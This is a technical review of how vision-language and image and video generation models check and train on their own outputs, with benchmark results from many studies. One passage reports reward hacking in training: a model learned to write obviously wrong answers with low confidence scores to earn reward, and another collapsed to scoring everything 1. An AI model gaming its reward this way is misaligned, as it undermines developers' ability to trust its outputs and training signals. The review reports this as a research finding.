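The control did about as well on TextVQA, so the gain came from the short answers, not from altering the pictures. With LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the vote scored 78.8%, the altered pictures 81.7% and the control 81.3%. The altered pictures also brought no benefit on ViLP, a benchmark designed so that the text suggests one answer and the picture shows another.

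Short answers may suit TextVQA because reading a sign takes little reasoning and the scoring program checks whether an answer matches an annotator's. The researchers also capped reasoned answers at 256 tokens, which may have cut some off before they reached a conclusion.

In an earlier run, Zheng and Kurban replaced the altered pictures with blank ones. Accuracy fell from 87.7% to 7.9% on TextVQA, but only from 26.3% to 23.4% on MATH-Vision. The short answers on TextVQA therefore depended heavily on the picture, yet using altered pictures still did not improve selection. A model can use the picture and still judge incorrectly, for example by misreading a blurred 6 as an 8.

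### Asking about one object at a time

Models that describe pictures often mention objects that are not there. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could recognise these errors in its own descriptions. The researchers had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs, used the dataset's labels to find the invented objects, and then asked the same model about each one separately. In one case, the model had described a clock on the wall but correctly answered no when asked whether there was a clock in the image.

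Removing the objects that the model rejected cut the share of captions with at least one invented object from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 14.3% to 9.3%.

These figures imply that the model confirmed about 61% of its invented objects when it checked them. Out of every 1,000 objects it first mentioned, 143 were invented. For the invented share to fall to 9.3%, about 88 of them must have remained, so the model rejected about 55.

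The test included only objects the researchers knew were invented, so the model could not wrongly reject a real one. A model that always answered no would have scored perfectly on this test but would have deleted every real object in practice.

LLaVA-1.5-7B had an F1 score of 85.9% on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether objects are in a picture. Half of the questions are about absent objects, and to get this score the model must have correctly answered no to at least about two-thirds of them. It seems to be much worse at rejecting objects it invented itself. Models may have the same problem with their own factual errors.

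Chen and colleagues then used the check in training. Their program builds a tree of possible captions, one sentence at a time. The model estimates the probability that each sentence mentions only things in the picture. The program also compares complete captions with the dataset's true list of objects, and the model grades the writing of those that pass. DPO then trains the model to prefer the better captions.

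| Training, one round | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| None | 49.0% |
| Self-check only | 46.7% |
| Self-check with tree search | 45.6% |
| True object list and writing grade, with tree search | 44.0% |
| Everything combined | 32.0% |

Adding the self-check to the version with the true object list cut the rate by 12 points, but without that list it had little effect. After three rounds of the full method, the rate was 27.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and it fell from 44.8% to 5.4% for a 13-billion-parameter version. Some of this improvement may have come from describing less. On another benchmark, the share of real objects that the smaller model mentioned fell from 49.6% to 45.7%.

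Training on a stronger model's captions made the problem worse. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 captions from Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of its responses containing invented details rose from 31.2% to 62.7%. They suggest that the stronger model described details LLaVA could not make out, so LLaVA learned to guess. Training on LLaVA's own unfiltered captions left the rate almost unchanged, at 30.6%.

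### Short checks and long arguments

The form of the check may explain why the picture seems useful in one experiment and almost irrelevant in the other. A question about a clock concerns one visible fact, and from the text alone a verifier can judge only whether a clock is plausible. A geometry solution combines measurements from the diagram with theorems and arithmetic, so a verifier can find an arithmetic error without the diagram. It also has the text of four long solutions to judge by.

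*When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. The questions covered photographs, charts, tables, medical scans and school science, and many had short answers. The model looked at the picture again, judged its answer with a yes or no, and tried again after a no. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Self-verification and retry |
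|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.1% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.5% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| InternVL3-2B | 56.5% | 57.2% | 59.4% |

Here self-verification worked better than voting, the opposite of the usual result on geometry. But the procedure also differed, because the model could write a new answer after rejecting its first.

Other results from the same study complicate the explanation that narrow questions are easier, because breaking the check into smaller parts did not consistently improve the model's judgment. Zhu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-3B write and answer its own check questions before giving a verdict. On questions about tables, accuracy was 52.8% without checking, 53.7% with one check question, 52.1% with two and 51.4% with three. The researchers suggest that the additional questions carry over the model's original uncertainty and introduce new errors. A narrow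 question may help only when it concerns the part of the answer that is wrong.

The wording of the check also affected accuracy. On questions about photographs, accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% across five versions of a direct yes-or-no prompt, and no version was best on every benchmark.

The form of the check is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation. The object and geometry experiments used different models and different kinds of verdict, and Chen and colleagues did not repeat the object questions without the picture. To settle this, researchers would need to have one model judge true and false claims about both objects and geometry, with and without the picture.

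### Larger judges and trained judges

When Zhu and colleagues used separate InternVL3 models with 2, 8, 14 and 38 billion parameters to judge the Qwen models' answers, accuracy usually rose with the size of the judge. The models that checked their own work in the experiments in this section had only 2 to 13 billion parameters, so the much larger models that most people use may not fail in the same way.

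Training a small model to judge its own answers can also help. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write an answer followed by a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer was to be right. They compared the scores with known answers during training.

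A simple reward for accurate scores failed within 17 steps. Most of the model's answers were right, so it learned to give nearly all of them a score of 1, much as text models collapsed into always saying yes.

Qiu and colleagues instead rewarded the model for scoring its right answers above its wrong ones. The reward for a right answer is the fraction of wrong answers in its group with lower scores, and the reward for a wrong answer is the fraction of right answers with higher scores. The model therefore gets no reward if it gives every answer the same score. Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and one wrong answer has a score of 0.5. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0 for the right answers and 2/3 for the wrong one.

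Adding this reward to the ordinary reward for correct answers created another problem, because a wrong answer with a suitably low score could earn a total of 1, the same as a right answer with a badly ranked score. So the model began to write obviously wrong answers and give them low scores. The researchers solved this by applying the answer reward only to the tokens of the answer and the ranking reward only to the tokens of the score.

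The next table shows accuracy on MathVista with eight answers per question. The comparison model had ordinary training on known answers but no training as a judge.

| Model writing the answers | How it chose among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | Majority vote | 62.9% |
| Comparison model | Its own judgement | 60.8% |
| Model trained to answer and judge | Its own scores | 65.0% |

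The two models' single answers were almost equally accurate, at 62.2% and 62.4%, so the improvement came from better selection. But when the trained judge chose among the comparison model's answers, accuracy was 60.5%, slightly below the 60.7% reached with an untrained judge. On MathVista, it had learned to judge its own answers without becoming a better judge of another model's. On tasks that involved using a phone, however, it also improved selection among an untrained model's answers, from 54.3% with the untrained judge to 64.7%.

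Zhu and colleagues likewise trained their models on known answers, and used the average of five yes-or-no checks to decide whether the model should try again. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 63.1%, compared with 57.5% with prompting alone. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from learning to judge, because their ablation lists the same accuracy on every benchmark for the untrained model and the model trained on answers alone. Such training would normally change at least some of these figures.

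### Rewarding a description that can replace the picture

A model gets the same reward for a correct final answer whether it guessed or looked carefully at the picture. In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to separately reward how well the model reads the picture.

1. The model receives the picture and the question, then writes a description, its reasoning and an answer.
2. The same model receives only the question and the description, and answers again.
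3. The first answer earns a reward if it matches the known answer. The description earns a separate reward if the second answer does.

Suppose a chart shows sales of 40 in May and 55 in June, and the question asks for the increase. Without the chart, the model can work out the answer, 15, from a description that gives both figures, but not from one that says only that sales rose.

The researchers trained three models on about 47,000 examples, with and without the description reward. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

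| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5% | 47.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5% | 50.7% | 52.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

For the Qwen models, most of the improvement came from ordinary training on known answers, and the description reward added less than two points. MiMo gained 3.5 points from that reward, largely because of an 11-point gain on one benchmark of visual number sense.

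It is less clear that the description reward made answers depend more on the picture. Li and colleagues measured how often a model answered correctly after giving a description that Gemini 2.5 Flash judged inadequate. They report average rates of 9.4% with the reward and 10.4% without it for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 9.8% and 10.1% for the 7-billion-parameter one. But the seven benchmark figures in the same table average 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it for the smaller model, and 8.7% either way for the larger one. On ViLP, the reward raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 51.3% to 52.6%.

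The model can also earn the reward without using the picture. If the text of the question is enough to guess the answer, any description will earn the reward, even an empty one. A description that states a correct guess will earn it too. Withholding the picture in the second step doesn't prevent this, because it only tests whether the description is sufficient to answer the question.

### Redrawing the picture from its caption

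ViPER gives the model visual feedback on its captions. The model writes a caption for a picture, and a separate image generator draws a new picture from it. If the caption leaves out the colour of a car, for example, the car in the new picture may be blue instead of red. The model uses such differences to list corrections to its caption. During training, it must produce these corrections from the original picture and caption.

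In the second stage, the model writes an instruction for a small change to the picture, such as removing an object, and an image generator makes the change. The model then learns to work out the instruction by comparing the two pictures. A separate text model checks whether its answer is close enough in meaning to the original instruction.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on 7,000 examples of the first task and 3,000 of the second. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 58.7% to 60.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 64.4% to 66.0% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Accuracy rose more on questions about fine visual detail, by 4.4 and 6.0 points respectively.

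Both stages contributed, and training on them in order worked better than mixing them. The main ablations did not remove or replace the image generators, so they do not show how much the redrawn pictures helped. The generators also add outside information and their own errors. If a caption correctly mentions three cups and the generator draws four, the mismatch is the generator's error. In the second stage, the instruction is known in advance, but the label is still wrong if the generator doesn't follow it.

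### Learning from overlooked parts of a picture

*Perception Before Supervision* (Venkatraman, Thawakar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for parts of a picture that the model can interpret when it zooms in but ignores when given the whole picture. The method uses no answer keys or outside models.

The model first writes a question about a small detail and answers it. The program then compares the model's probabilities for that answer with three versions of the picture: the whole picture, an enlarged region, and the whole picture with that region blurred. Let D measure the difference between two sets of probabilities, with 0 meaning that they are the same, and let H be the entropy of the first token of the answer. The program keeps a region if

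D(enlarged, whole) ≥ 0.05, D(blurred, whole) ≤ 0.05, and H(enlarged) < H(whole).

Suppose the question asks for the number on a distant bus. Given the whole picture, the model spreads its probability across 18, 16 and 13. Blurring the bus doesn't change these probabilities, so the model was probably not using that region. Enlarging the bus shifts most of the probability to 16.

Training moves the model's probabilities for the whole picture towards those for the enlarged region and away from those for the blurred version. For each token, the main part of the loss is

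D(enlarged, whole) + 0.5 × max(0, 0.1 + D(enlarged, whole) − D(blurred, whole)).

The second term becomes zero once the model's probabilities are closer to the enlarged version than to the blurred one by at least 0.1. A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

The program obtained about 2,590 training examples from 15,000 unlabelled pictures. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on OCRBench, which tests reading text in pictures, and on questions about fine visual detail in the MMStar benchmark.

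| Training | OCRBench | Fine visual detail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 60.3% |
| Random regions | 83.8% | 61.1% |
| Selected regions, without the second term | 84.1% | 61.5% |
| Full method | 86.4% | 63.6% |

Random regions gave less than a third of the full gain, so most of the gain depended on selecting regions the model had overlooked. The model also improved on all ten other measures, though by only 0.6 points on SEED-Image, a broader test. The best of six competing self-training methods reached 83.3% on OCRBench. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 81.7% to 84.4%.

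These results are good evidence that purely self-generated feedback can improve a model's use of images when the feedback depends on the images. Other methods relied on known answers, true object lists or image generators for their gains. Venkatraman and colleagues get their training signal from the difference between the same model's answers with a clear view of an image and with a poor view.

However, the selection rule checks only whether enlarging a region makes the model more confident, so it can select examples with wrong answers. If a question asks how many people are on a bench and the enlarged region shows only two of the three, the model may confidently answer "two". Training would then teach it to give that answer for the whole picture. The overall gains suggest that helpful examples outweighed such mistakes in one pass over the data, but the researchers did not test whether this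 would remain true over repeated rounds.

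## Image generation judged by the model's own understanding

A unified multimodal model both interprets and generates images. It can answer questions about photographs and about pictures it has generated, so it can grade its own pictures and learn from the grades.

### Training on unselected pictures

Early work on self-training in image generation examined training without grading. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023) repeatedly trained image models on the output of earlier models. Unless each round included enough fresh real pictures, the output gradually lost quality or variety. Choosing better-looking pictures for the next round preserved quality, but variety fell faster.

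Ferbach and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what selection does. Suppose people pick favourites from a large set of candidates, preferring pictures with a higher reward r(x), and the next model trains only on the favourites. The probability of picture x then changes from p(x) to

p′(x) = p(x) · e^(r(x)) / E[e^r],

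where E[e^r] is the average of e^r over the current model's pictures. This is the same reweighting as in penalised reinforcement learning with β = 1. The average reward rises each round, while probability gathers on the pictures with the highest rewards.

A more recent experiment shows that one round of training a model on its own pictures, without selecting among them, can raise some scores and lower others. In *SRUM*, Jin, Niu and colleagues (2025) had the unified model Bagel draw pictures from a set of prompts, then trained it on all the pictures. Its average over six categories fell from 84.7% to 83.0% on GenEval, where object detectors check pictures for the requested objects, colours and positions. Its score rose from 43.8 to 45.4 out of 100 on T2I-ReasonBench, which includes idioms and scientific scenes.

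The gain may come from how Bagel made the training pictures. It reasoned in words before drawing them, but drew without reasoning in the T2I-ReasonBench test. Training could therefore have taught it to draw some things directly that it previously had to reason about first.

### Why judging may be easier than drawing

Suppose a prompt has six requirements and a model meets each of them 80% of the time, independently. Only 26% of its pictures will meet all six, but a set of eight pictures has a 91% chance of including at least one that does. To find one, the model only has to answer narrow questions, such as whether a picture contains four monkeys.

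*Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that developers of unified models give understanding more training than generation, and train the two abilities largely separately. A model may therefore recognise that a cat is on the wrong side of a dog without using that knowledge when it draws. Understanding loses its advantage over generation if the model ignores the picture when judging, as some vision-language models do.

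### Scoring the whole picture and its regions

SRUM, the method Jin and colleagues propose, turns the model's judgement into a separate training weight for each part of a picture.

1. The model reasons about a prompt and draws a picture.
2. A program marks out regions of the picture. For Bagel, this is the separate segmentation model SAM, while the unified model BLIP3-o can find regions itself.
3. The model names the object in each region and scores it from −1 to 1 for relevance and visual quality.
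4. It also scores the layout of the whole picture, and the training code rescales this score to between 0 and 1.
5. Training updates the part of the model that draws. The part that judges stays fixed.

Bagel generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. In training, the code adds noise to a picture and penalises the model's error in predicting how to remove it. SRUM multiplies that error by

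α · R + 0.5,

where α is the layout score and R is the region's score. A positive weight teaches the model to draw the region that way, and a negative weight pushes the model away from it.

| Region score R | Layout score α | Training weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 1 | −0.30 |
| −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| any | 0 | 0.50 |

The added 0.5 keeps the model close to its own pictures, and removing it made results significantly worse. But it also means that the model learns even from a picture with the worst possible layout, where α = 0, as it would from an ordinary example.

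The model's scores can be too high. For the prompt "a microwave hidden by a horse", it gave one picture a perfect layout score because the horse hid the microwave. But when it scored the picture's regions, it identified a microwave in one that covered about a fifth of the picture.

Training raised Bagel's score on T2I-CompBench, a test of pictures with several objects and attributes, from 82.2 to 86.6 out of 100. When Bagel reasoned before drawing, training raised the score from 84.5 to 88.4. The paper's headline gain, from 82.2 to 88.4, therefore includes the benefit of reasoning as well as training. BLIP3-o gained only 1.1 points.

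A Qwen vision-language model judged these pictures. Older automatic measures showed smaller gains, between 1.3 and 3.3 points for Bagel without reasoning. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the older measures, which they say handle complex prompts poorly. The difference could also arise because the Qwen judge makes some of the same mistakes as Bagel.

Both kinds of score contributed to the gains. Removing the regional scores lowered the result by 1.0 point when Bagel generated images directly and by 0.8 points when it reasoned first. Layout scores alone hardly improved fine detail.

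The researchers also replaced Bagel's judgement with that of outside models. Using a Qwen judge with 32 billion parameters led to a score of 88.0, compared with 88.4 using Bagel's own judgement. Bagel's judgements also correlated more strongly with the final evaluator's scores (0.58 against 0.43). The 0.4-point difference is too small to show that self-judgement is better, but the larger judge brought no advantage here.

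### Recovering the prompt from the picture

Pan and colleagues' method, GvU, needs no written verdict. The model looks at a picture it has drawn and calculates how likely it would be to write the original prompt as a description. For a prompt T with L tokens and a picture I, the reward is

P(T | I) = [p(T₁ | I) × p(T₂ | I, T₁) × … × p(T_L | I, T₁, …, T_{L−1})]^(1/L).

Suppose the prompt is "three red apples", with one token per word. Given a correct picture, the words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the reward is their geometric mean, 0.48. If the picture shows only two apples and the probability of "three" falls to 0.02, the reward drops to 0.22. In a thirty-token prompt, the same tenfold fall in one word's probability would lower the reward by only 7%, so a single counting error may be hard to distinguish from other small differences.

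If the model judged only the text and ignored the picture, every picture drawn from the same prompt would get the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from GRPO. This helps guard against ignoring the picture, but a wrong picture could still earn a high reward, for example if it had the prompt written across it.

The researchers trained X-Omni, a unified model that generates image tokens and then turns them into a picture, on 50,000 prompts without any images. Its GenEval score rose from 68% to 81%. On GenEval++, which has more complex prompts, it rose from 28.2% to 40.4%. The score for prompts combining position and number rose from 15% to 52.5%, but the score for plain counting fell from 50% to 40%. Judging by the scores, each category appears to have 40 prompts, so the drop in counting is about four pictures.

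Pan and colleagues also trained an earlier version of X-Omni, which understood pictures about as well but drew them much worse, to test whether a wider gap between judging and drawing helps. Its GenEval score rose from 21% to about 50%, and they conclude that the wider gap made training more effective. However, the weaker version had more room to improve. It covered 37% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 41% for the stronger version, so the results don't clearly support that conclusion.

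Better image generation improved the model's overall understanding only slightly. Its scores in five categories of the visual benchmark MMT-Bench rose by 1.4 to 5.1 points, but its total score rose by only 0.2.

### Rewards in both directions

*Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, SUDER, that uses almost the same reward for pictures and adds one for captions. SUDER rewards a picture by the average log-probability of its prompt, the logarithm of GvU's reward. It rewards a caption by the average log-probability of the original picture's tokens, given the caption. A caption that mentions a red car should make the tokens for a red car more likely than one that mentions only a street.

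Janus-Pro-7B was trained on 5,600 prompts and 5,600 unrelated pictures. For each input, the model produced eight outputs and learned to prefer the one with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. The table shows scores out of 100 on two categories of T2I-CompBench and on LLaVABench, which tests answers about images.

| Training | Colours drawn correctly | Textures drawn correctly | LLaVABench |
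|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 48.5 | 74.0 |
| Captions only | 53.1 | 41.4 | 81.4 |
| Pictures only | 78.2 | 72.7 | 77.3 |
| Both | 77.7 | 72.9 | 81.5 |

The same weights handle both interpreting images and drawing them, but improving one ability doesn't automatically improve the other. Training on captions alone made the model worse at drawing, while training on pictures alone slightly improved its answers about images.

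Hong and colleagues also trained two separate models, one to draw images and one to interpret them. They updated the models in turn, using each to reward the other. This worked better on both tasks than a single shared model. They suggest that a specialised model gives better rewards, although two models also have twice as many parameters.

### Comparing a drawing with a photograph

*Ask, Solve, Generate* (Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) starts from unlabelled pictures instead of prompts. The model captions a real picture and draws a new one from the caption. It then answers the same questions about both pictures and earns a reward when its answers match. If the original shows three cups and the drawing shows four, a question about the number of cups should get different answers.

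The model also captions the drawing, and a program compares the two captions. For some models, the program uses a fixed outside model that measures how well a picture matches a text, so the reward isn't always entirely self-generated.

Using 10,000 pictures, this method raised the GenEval scores of three models with different architectures by three points each. For BLIP3-o, removing the question-matching reward eliminated the whole gain, and removing the caption comparison eliminated two of the three points. Training also taught BLIP3-o to answer questions more consistently. Without that part of the training, its GenEval score rose by two points instead of three, so improving the judge seems to have helped a little.

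The researchers kept most of the weights fixed and trained small add-on modules with about 0.8% as many parameters as the model. When they trained all the weights with the same rewards, BLIP3-o scored 83% on GenEval, one point lower than before training. Limiting how much the model can change may protect it from errors in its own judgement.

Matching answers can also hide errors. If the model miscounts the cups in both pictures in the same way, a faulty drawing will still earn the reward.

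### What improves and what doesn't

The table compares the four methods on GenEval. Object detectors assign these scores, so they don't depend on the model's own grading.

| GenEval category | SRUM (Bagel) | GvU (X-Omni) | SUDER (Janus-Pro-7B) | Ask, Solve, Generate (Bagel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 99% → 98% | 100% → 100% | 97% → 99% | 99% → 99% |
| Counting | 81% → 83% | 60% → 74% | 57% → 70% | 81% → 87% |
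| Position | 64% → 64% | 40% → 61% | 77% → 82% | 64% → 67% |
| Colour of each object | 82% → 83% | 26% → 58% | 64% → 71% | 63% → 72% |

The two teams that used Bagel report very different starting scores for colour, 82% and 63%, so the columns are not directly comparable. Even so, the results are fairly consistent. Scores for the number, position and colour of objects, which a short question can check, tend to improve. There is almost no room for improvement in drawing a single object.

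There is much less evidence that beauty or realism improves. Jin and colleagues list the prompt "Generate a particularly beautiful chair" among SRUM's failures and explain that their method doesn't focus on appearance. SRUM's regional scores do penalise visible distortions. A reward for recovering the prompt probably wouldn't, because a picture of a woman waving a six-fingered hand still fits the description "a woman waving".

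### Looking at the picture and trying again

A model can also revise a picture without further training. In *Thinking in Pictures*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 visual puzzles. The model sees example pictures, such as an object before and after a rotation, and must work out what to draw next. A Gemini model scores the drawing against the correct one, with most of the weight on the reasoning.

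Bagel scored 33.6 out of 100 when it drew directly, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview scored 59.1. The table shows how much four other procedures changed these scores.

| Procedure | Bagel | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| One round of self-reflection | +3.7 | +7.0 |
| Two rounds of self-reflection | −3.2 | +9.4 |
| The model writes its answer in words, then draws | +6.1 | +7.4 |
| Researchers supply the correct answer in words | +12.4 | +4.9 |

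Bagel's score fell by about seven points in the second round. As with written reasoning, the likely reason is that revision also damaged parts that were already right.

Bagel benefited more from writing out the answer before drawing than from looking at its finished picture. It did better still when given the correct answer, but scored only 46.0. It therefore had trouble both working out what to draw and drawing it, and better self-criticism could solve only part of the problem.

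Gemini's gains may be overstated because the judge belongs to the same model family and may overrate pictures that Gemini has revised toward features both models rate highly. The judge's ratings agreed well with people's, with a correlation of 0.77, but people rated only pictures generated directly, without revision.

### Separate critics

Some systems use a separate, fixed model as the critic. Researchers can then change the critic while keeping the image generator the same, which tests the effect of verifier strength more directly.

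*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used this design to train the generator Qwen-Image-2512. A critic finds faults in a draft and writes a more explicit prompt. If the draft shows three cups instead of two, for example, the critic rewrites the prompt to stress that there must be exactly two. The generator is given only the original prompt. Through self-distillation, it learns to match the noise-removal steps of a slowly updated copy of itself that is given the new prompt.

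The critic was usually a Qwen vision-language model. In one version, the generator redrew the picture from the new prompt, and the training code kept the prompt only if the critic accepted the new picture. Another version skipped this check and used a stronger critic, GPT-5.6-Luna. All scores below are out of 100.

| Training | GenEval | GenEval2 | Text in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 32.6 | 77.1 |
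| Qwen critic | 80.8 | 32.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen critic, with new prompts checked | 81.8 | 35.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna critic | 88.2 | 35.5 | 77.5 |

The stronger critic, GPT-5.6-Luna, did better than the unchecked Qwen critic on all three tests. This supports the idea that verifier strength limits improvement, although the GPT-5.6-Luna run on GenEval has no matched starting score. The largest difference on GenEval was in positions, which another model rated 9.9 out of 10 after training with GPT-5.6-Luna and 8.8 after training with Qwen.

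But checking the new prompts made the Qwen critic almost as useful on GenEval2 and more useful for text. Redrawing the picture can show when a critic's sensible advice doesn't help the generator. Improvement was also least reliable for text, where one version lost a point and the best gained about two.

Criticism at the time of use still helped after training. On GenEval2, one revision after feedback raised the untrained generator's score by 10.6 points, while training with checked prompts raised its score without revision by 3.2. With both training and revision, the generator scored 46.2. Training lowered scores by one to four points out of 100 on prompts the generator had already handled well.

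A capable critic can also teach a generator to add details that nobody asked for. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that drew three monkeys when the prompt asked for four. The critic's revised prompt corrected the number but also put the monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light. In the paper's experiments, a critic with 32 billion parameters added unrequested settings or lighting to 59% to 74% of its revised prompts.

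One experiment measured the effect by telling the critic to add warm sunset light to every prompt it revised. Before training, 2.2% of pictures from the generator SD3.5-M showed a sunset. After five rounds of training on the revised prompts, more than 80% did, even though the copy supplying the training signal stayed fixed. A related method that updated this copy each round reached 98% within two rounds.

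Their solution, Hindsight Twins, has the critic write one description with a gap in it. The training code fills the gap once with the correction and once with the error, giving two prompts that differ only in "four" and "three". If v(x) is the copy's predicted direction for removing noise under prompt x, the generator learns to match

v(original prompt) + λ · w · [v(description with correction) − v(description with error)].

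The factor λ sets the strength of the correction, and w gives more weight to the early, noisy steps, when the picture's layout forms. The mossy log and the sunset appear in both descriptions, so subtracting one direction from the other should largely cancel their effects. The code also gives both prompts the same internal representation outside the gap, because changing one word would otherwise alter how the text encoder represents the rest.

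The share of sunset pictures from SD3.5-M stayed below 4%. On held-out GenEval2 prompts, the method raised the scores of Qwen-Image-2512 and SD3.5-M by about 11 points each and the score of a third generator, FLUX.2-klein, by 1.9 points.

These results suggest that a stronger verifier may not be enough. The critic found the right error, but training on its full rewrite also taught the generator the critic's preferences in scenery. A score that measured only whether the output met the prompt's requirements wouldn't have shown this.

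### Charts drawn by code

*METAL* (2025) has a vision-language model write code that reproduces a given chart. One critic compares the resulting chart with the target, and another reads the code. A revision step then rewrites the code using both critiques. The same underlying model can play all these roles, but the target chart supplies an outside reference.

The two critics can detect different errors. Overlapping labels may be obvious in the picture but hard to predict from the code. It may be hard to see that an axis ends at 95 instead of 100, but the exact number is in the code. The visual critic can also detect that a line has the wrong colour, and the code critic can find the instruction that sets the colour.

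METAL improved on the best previous result by about 5%, and separating the visual and code critiques worked better than combining them. Its performance kept rising as computation increased from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Running the code shows what the program draws, but the model still has to judge whether the chart matches the target. A photograph-like picture usually has no program to inspect, so the critic has to find every error in the image itself.

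## Video: judging motion, time and physics

A verifier for videos must check how the frames follow one another as well as what each frame shows, which is all a verifier for pictures checks. This is because a video can show something impossible even if every frame looks right. For example, the frames of a glass breaking are ordinary in their original order but impossible in reverse. A cup that passes behind a box should come out the other side as the same cup, and a dropped ball should speed up as it falls.

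Vision-language models often see only a sample of a video's frames. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) showed its judges eight frames per video. In a five-second video, those frames are about 0.6 seconds apart. A ball dropped from one metre lands after 0.45 seconds, so the whole fall can happen between two frames. With 32 frames, a judge would see the ball in the air two or three times. Two positions give only an average speed, so the judge needs three to tell whether the speed is changing. The PhysicsLENS evaluator therefore also tracks points through the video, measures their speed and acceleration, and checks whether they disappear.

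A judge can miss some errors even if it sees every frame. Milkey and colleagues gave four video generators a starting picture and a description of a property it did not show, for example that the tea in a teapot was as thick as molasses. Human raters found 47 of the 119 videos plausible, but 34 of those 47 did not reflect the stated property. All four generators showed the tea pouring plausibly, but not like molasses. A judge would have to compare the motion with the prompt to notice this error.

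MAGI, the generator with the highest plausibility rating, completed only 6.7% of these tasks, and the robot in its videos often hardly moved. A training loop that rewarded only plausibility could therefore teach a generator to make nearly still videos.

### How well models detect physical violations

*VideoPhy-2*, a 2025 benchmark of generated videos of physical actions, is often cited for the claim that general-purpose models judge physics unreliably. Several later benchmarks support this claim. *RoboJudge* (2026) found that existing judges, including frontier models, agreed poorly with people about robot videos. In *PhysVista* (2026), most models did badly at naming the physical principles a video broke, even when the violation was easy to see. *PhyGround* (2026) warns that general-purpose judges may miss subtle violations in videos that look plausible.

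*Principia* (2026) asked models to pass or fail real and rendered videos, some of which broke a physical rule. No model's average agreement with the truth exceeded 0.7, which the paper calls near chance. That may be too harsh on the best models. If half the videos broke a rule and a model judged 70% of each half correctly, keeping only the videos it passed would raise the share that obeyed the rules from 50% to 70%.

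Stronger models do much better on the narrow question of whether a generated video shows something passing through a solid obstacle, or an obstacle vanishing as the viewer approaches it. In *Non-penetrating World Models*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared four models' verdicts with human labels on 269 videos, 44 of which contained a violation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures. The ratio compares acceptance rates for sound and faulty videos, as in the earlier worked example.

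| Judge | Violations caught | Sound videos wrongly rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 5% | 10.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 1% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59% | 5% | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 4% | 2.1 |

If only 20% of a generator's videos were physically plausible, filtering with Claude Opus 5.5 would raise that share to about 72%, and filtering with Qwen3.8-27B to 37%. The ratios are rough because the test had so few violations. Walking through a wall is a large, well-defined error, so these results are weak evidence of whether the same judges would detect a ball that falls slightly too slowly.

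### Where the feedback comes from

Unified models can grade their own pictures in words, but most video generators only turn noise into video, so a developer who wants a verdict or a critique usually has to get it from somewhere else. *Self-Refining Video Sampling* (Jang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) uses the generator itself as the source of feedback. *VideoAgent* (Soni, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2024) and *PhysLoop* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) rely on other models and on simulators.

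| System | Source of the feedback | What the feedback changes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-refining sampling (Jang and colleagues) | The generator's own predictions | A video in progress |
| NoPeWorld (Dai and colleagues) | The generator's internal states, read by a network trained on a simulator's labels | The user's command to move |
| VideoAgent (Soni and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo and a robot's success in simulation | The video, then the generator's weights |
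| PhysLoop (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra and a physics simulator | The finished video |

Only self-refining sampling is purely self-generated, and it does not train the generator.

### Refining a video without a verifier

Jang and colleagues used generators that, like Bagel, remove noise in steps. The variable t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished video, z is the unfinished video, and u(z, t) is the direction in which the generator would change z. The method adds a small loop to the early steps.

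1. The generator predicts the finished video: ẑ = z + (1 − t) · u(z, t).
2. The program mixes this prediction with new random noise ε: z = t · ẑ + (1 − t) · ε.
3. After two or three repetitions, the generator continues as usual.

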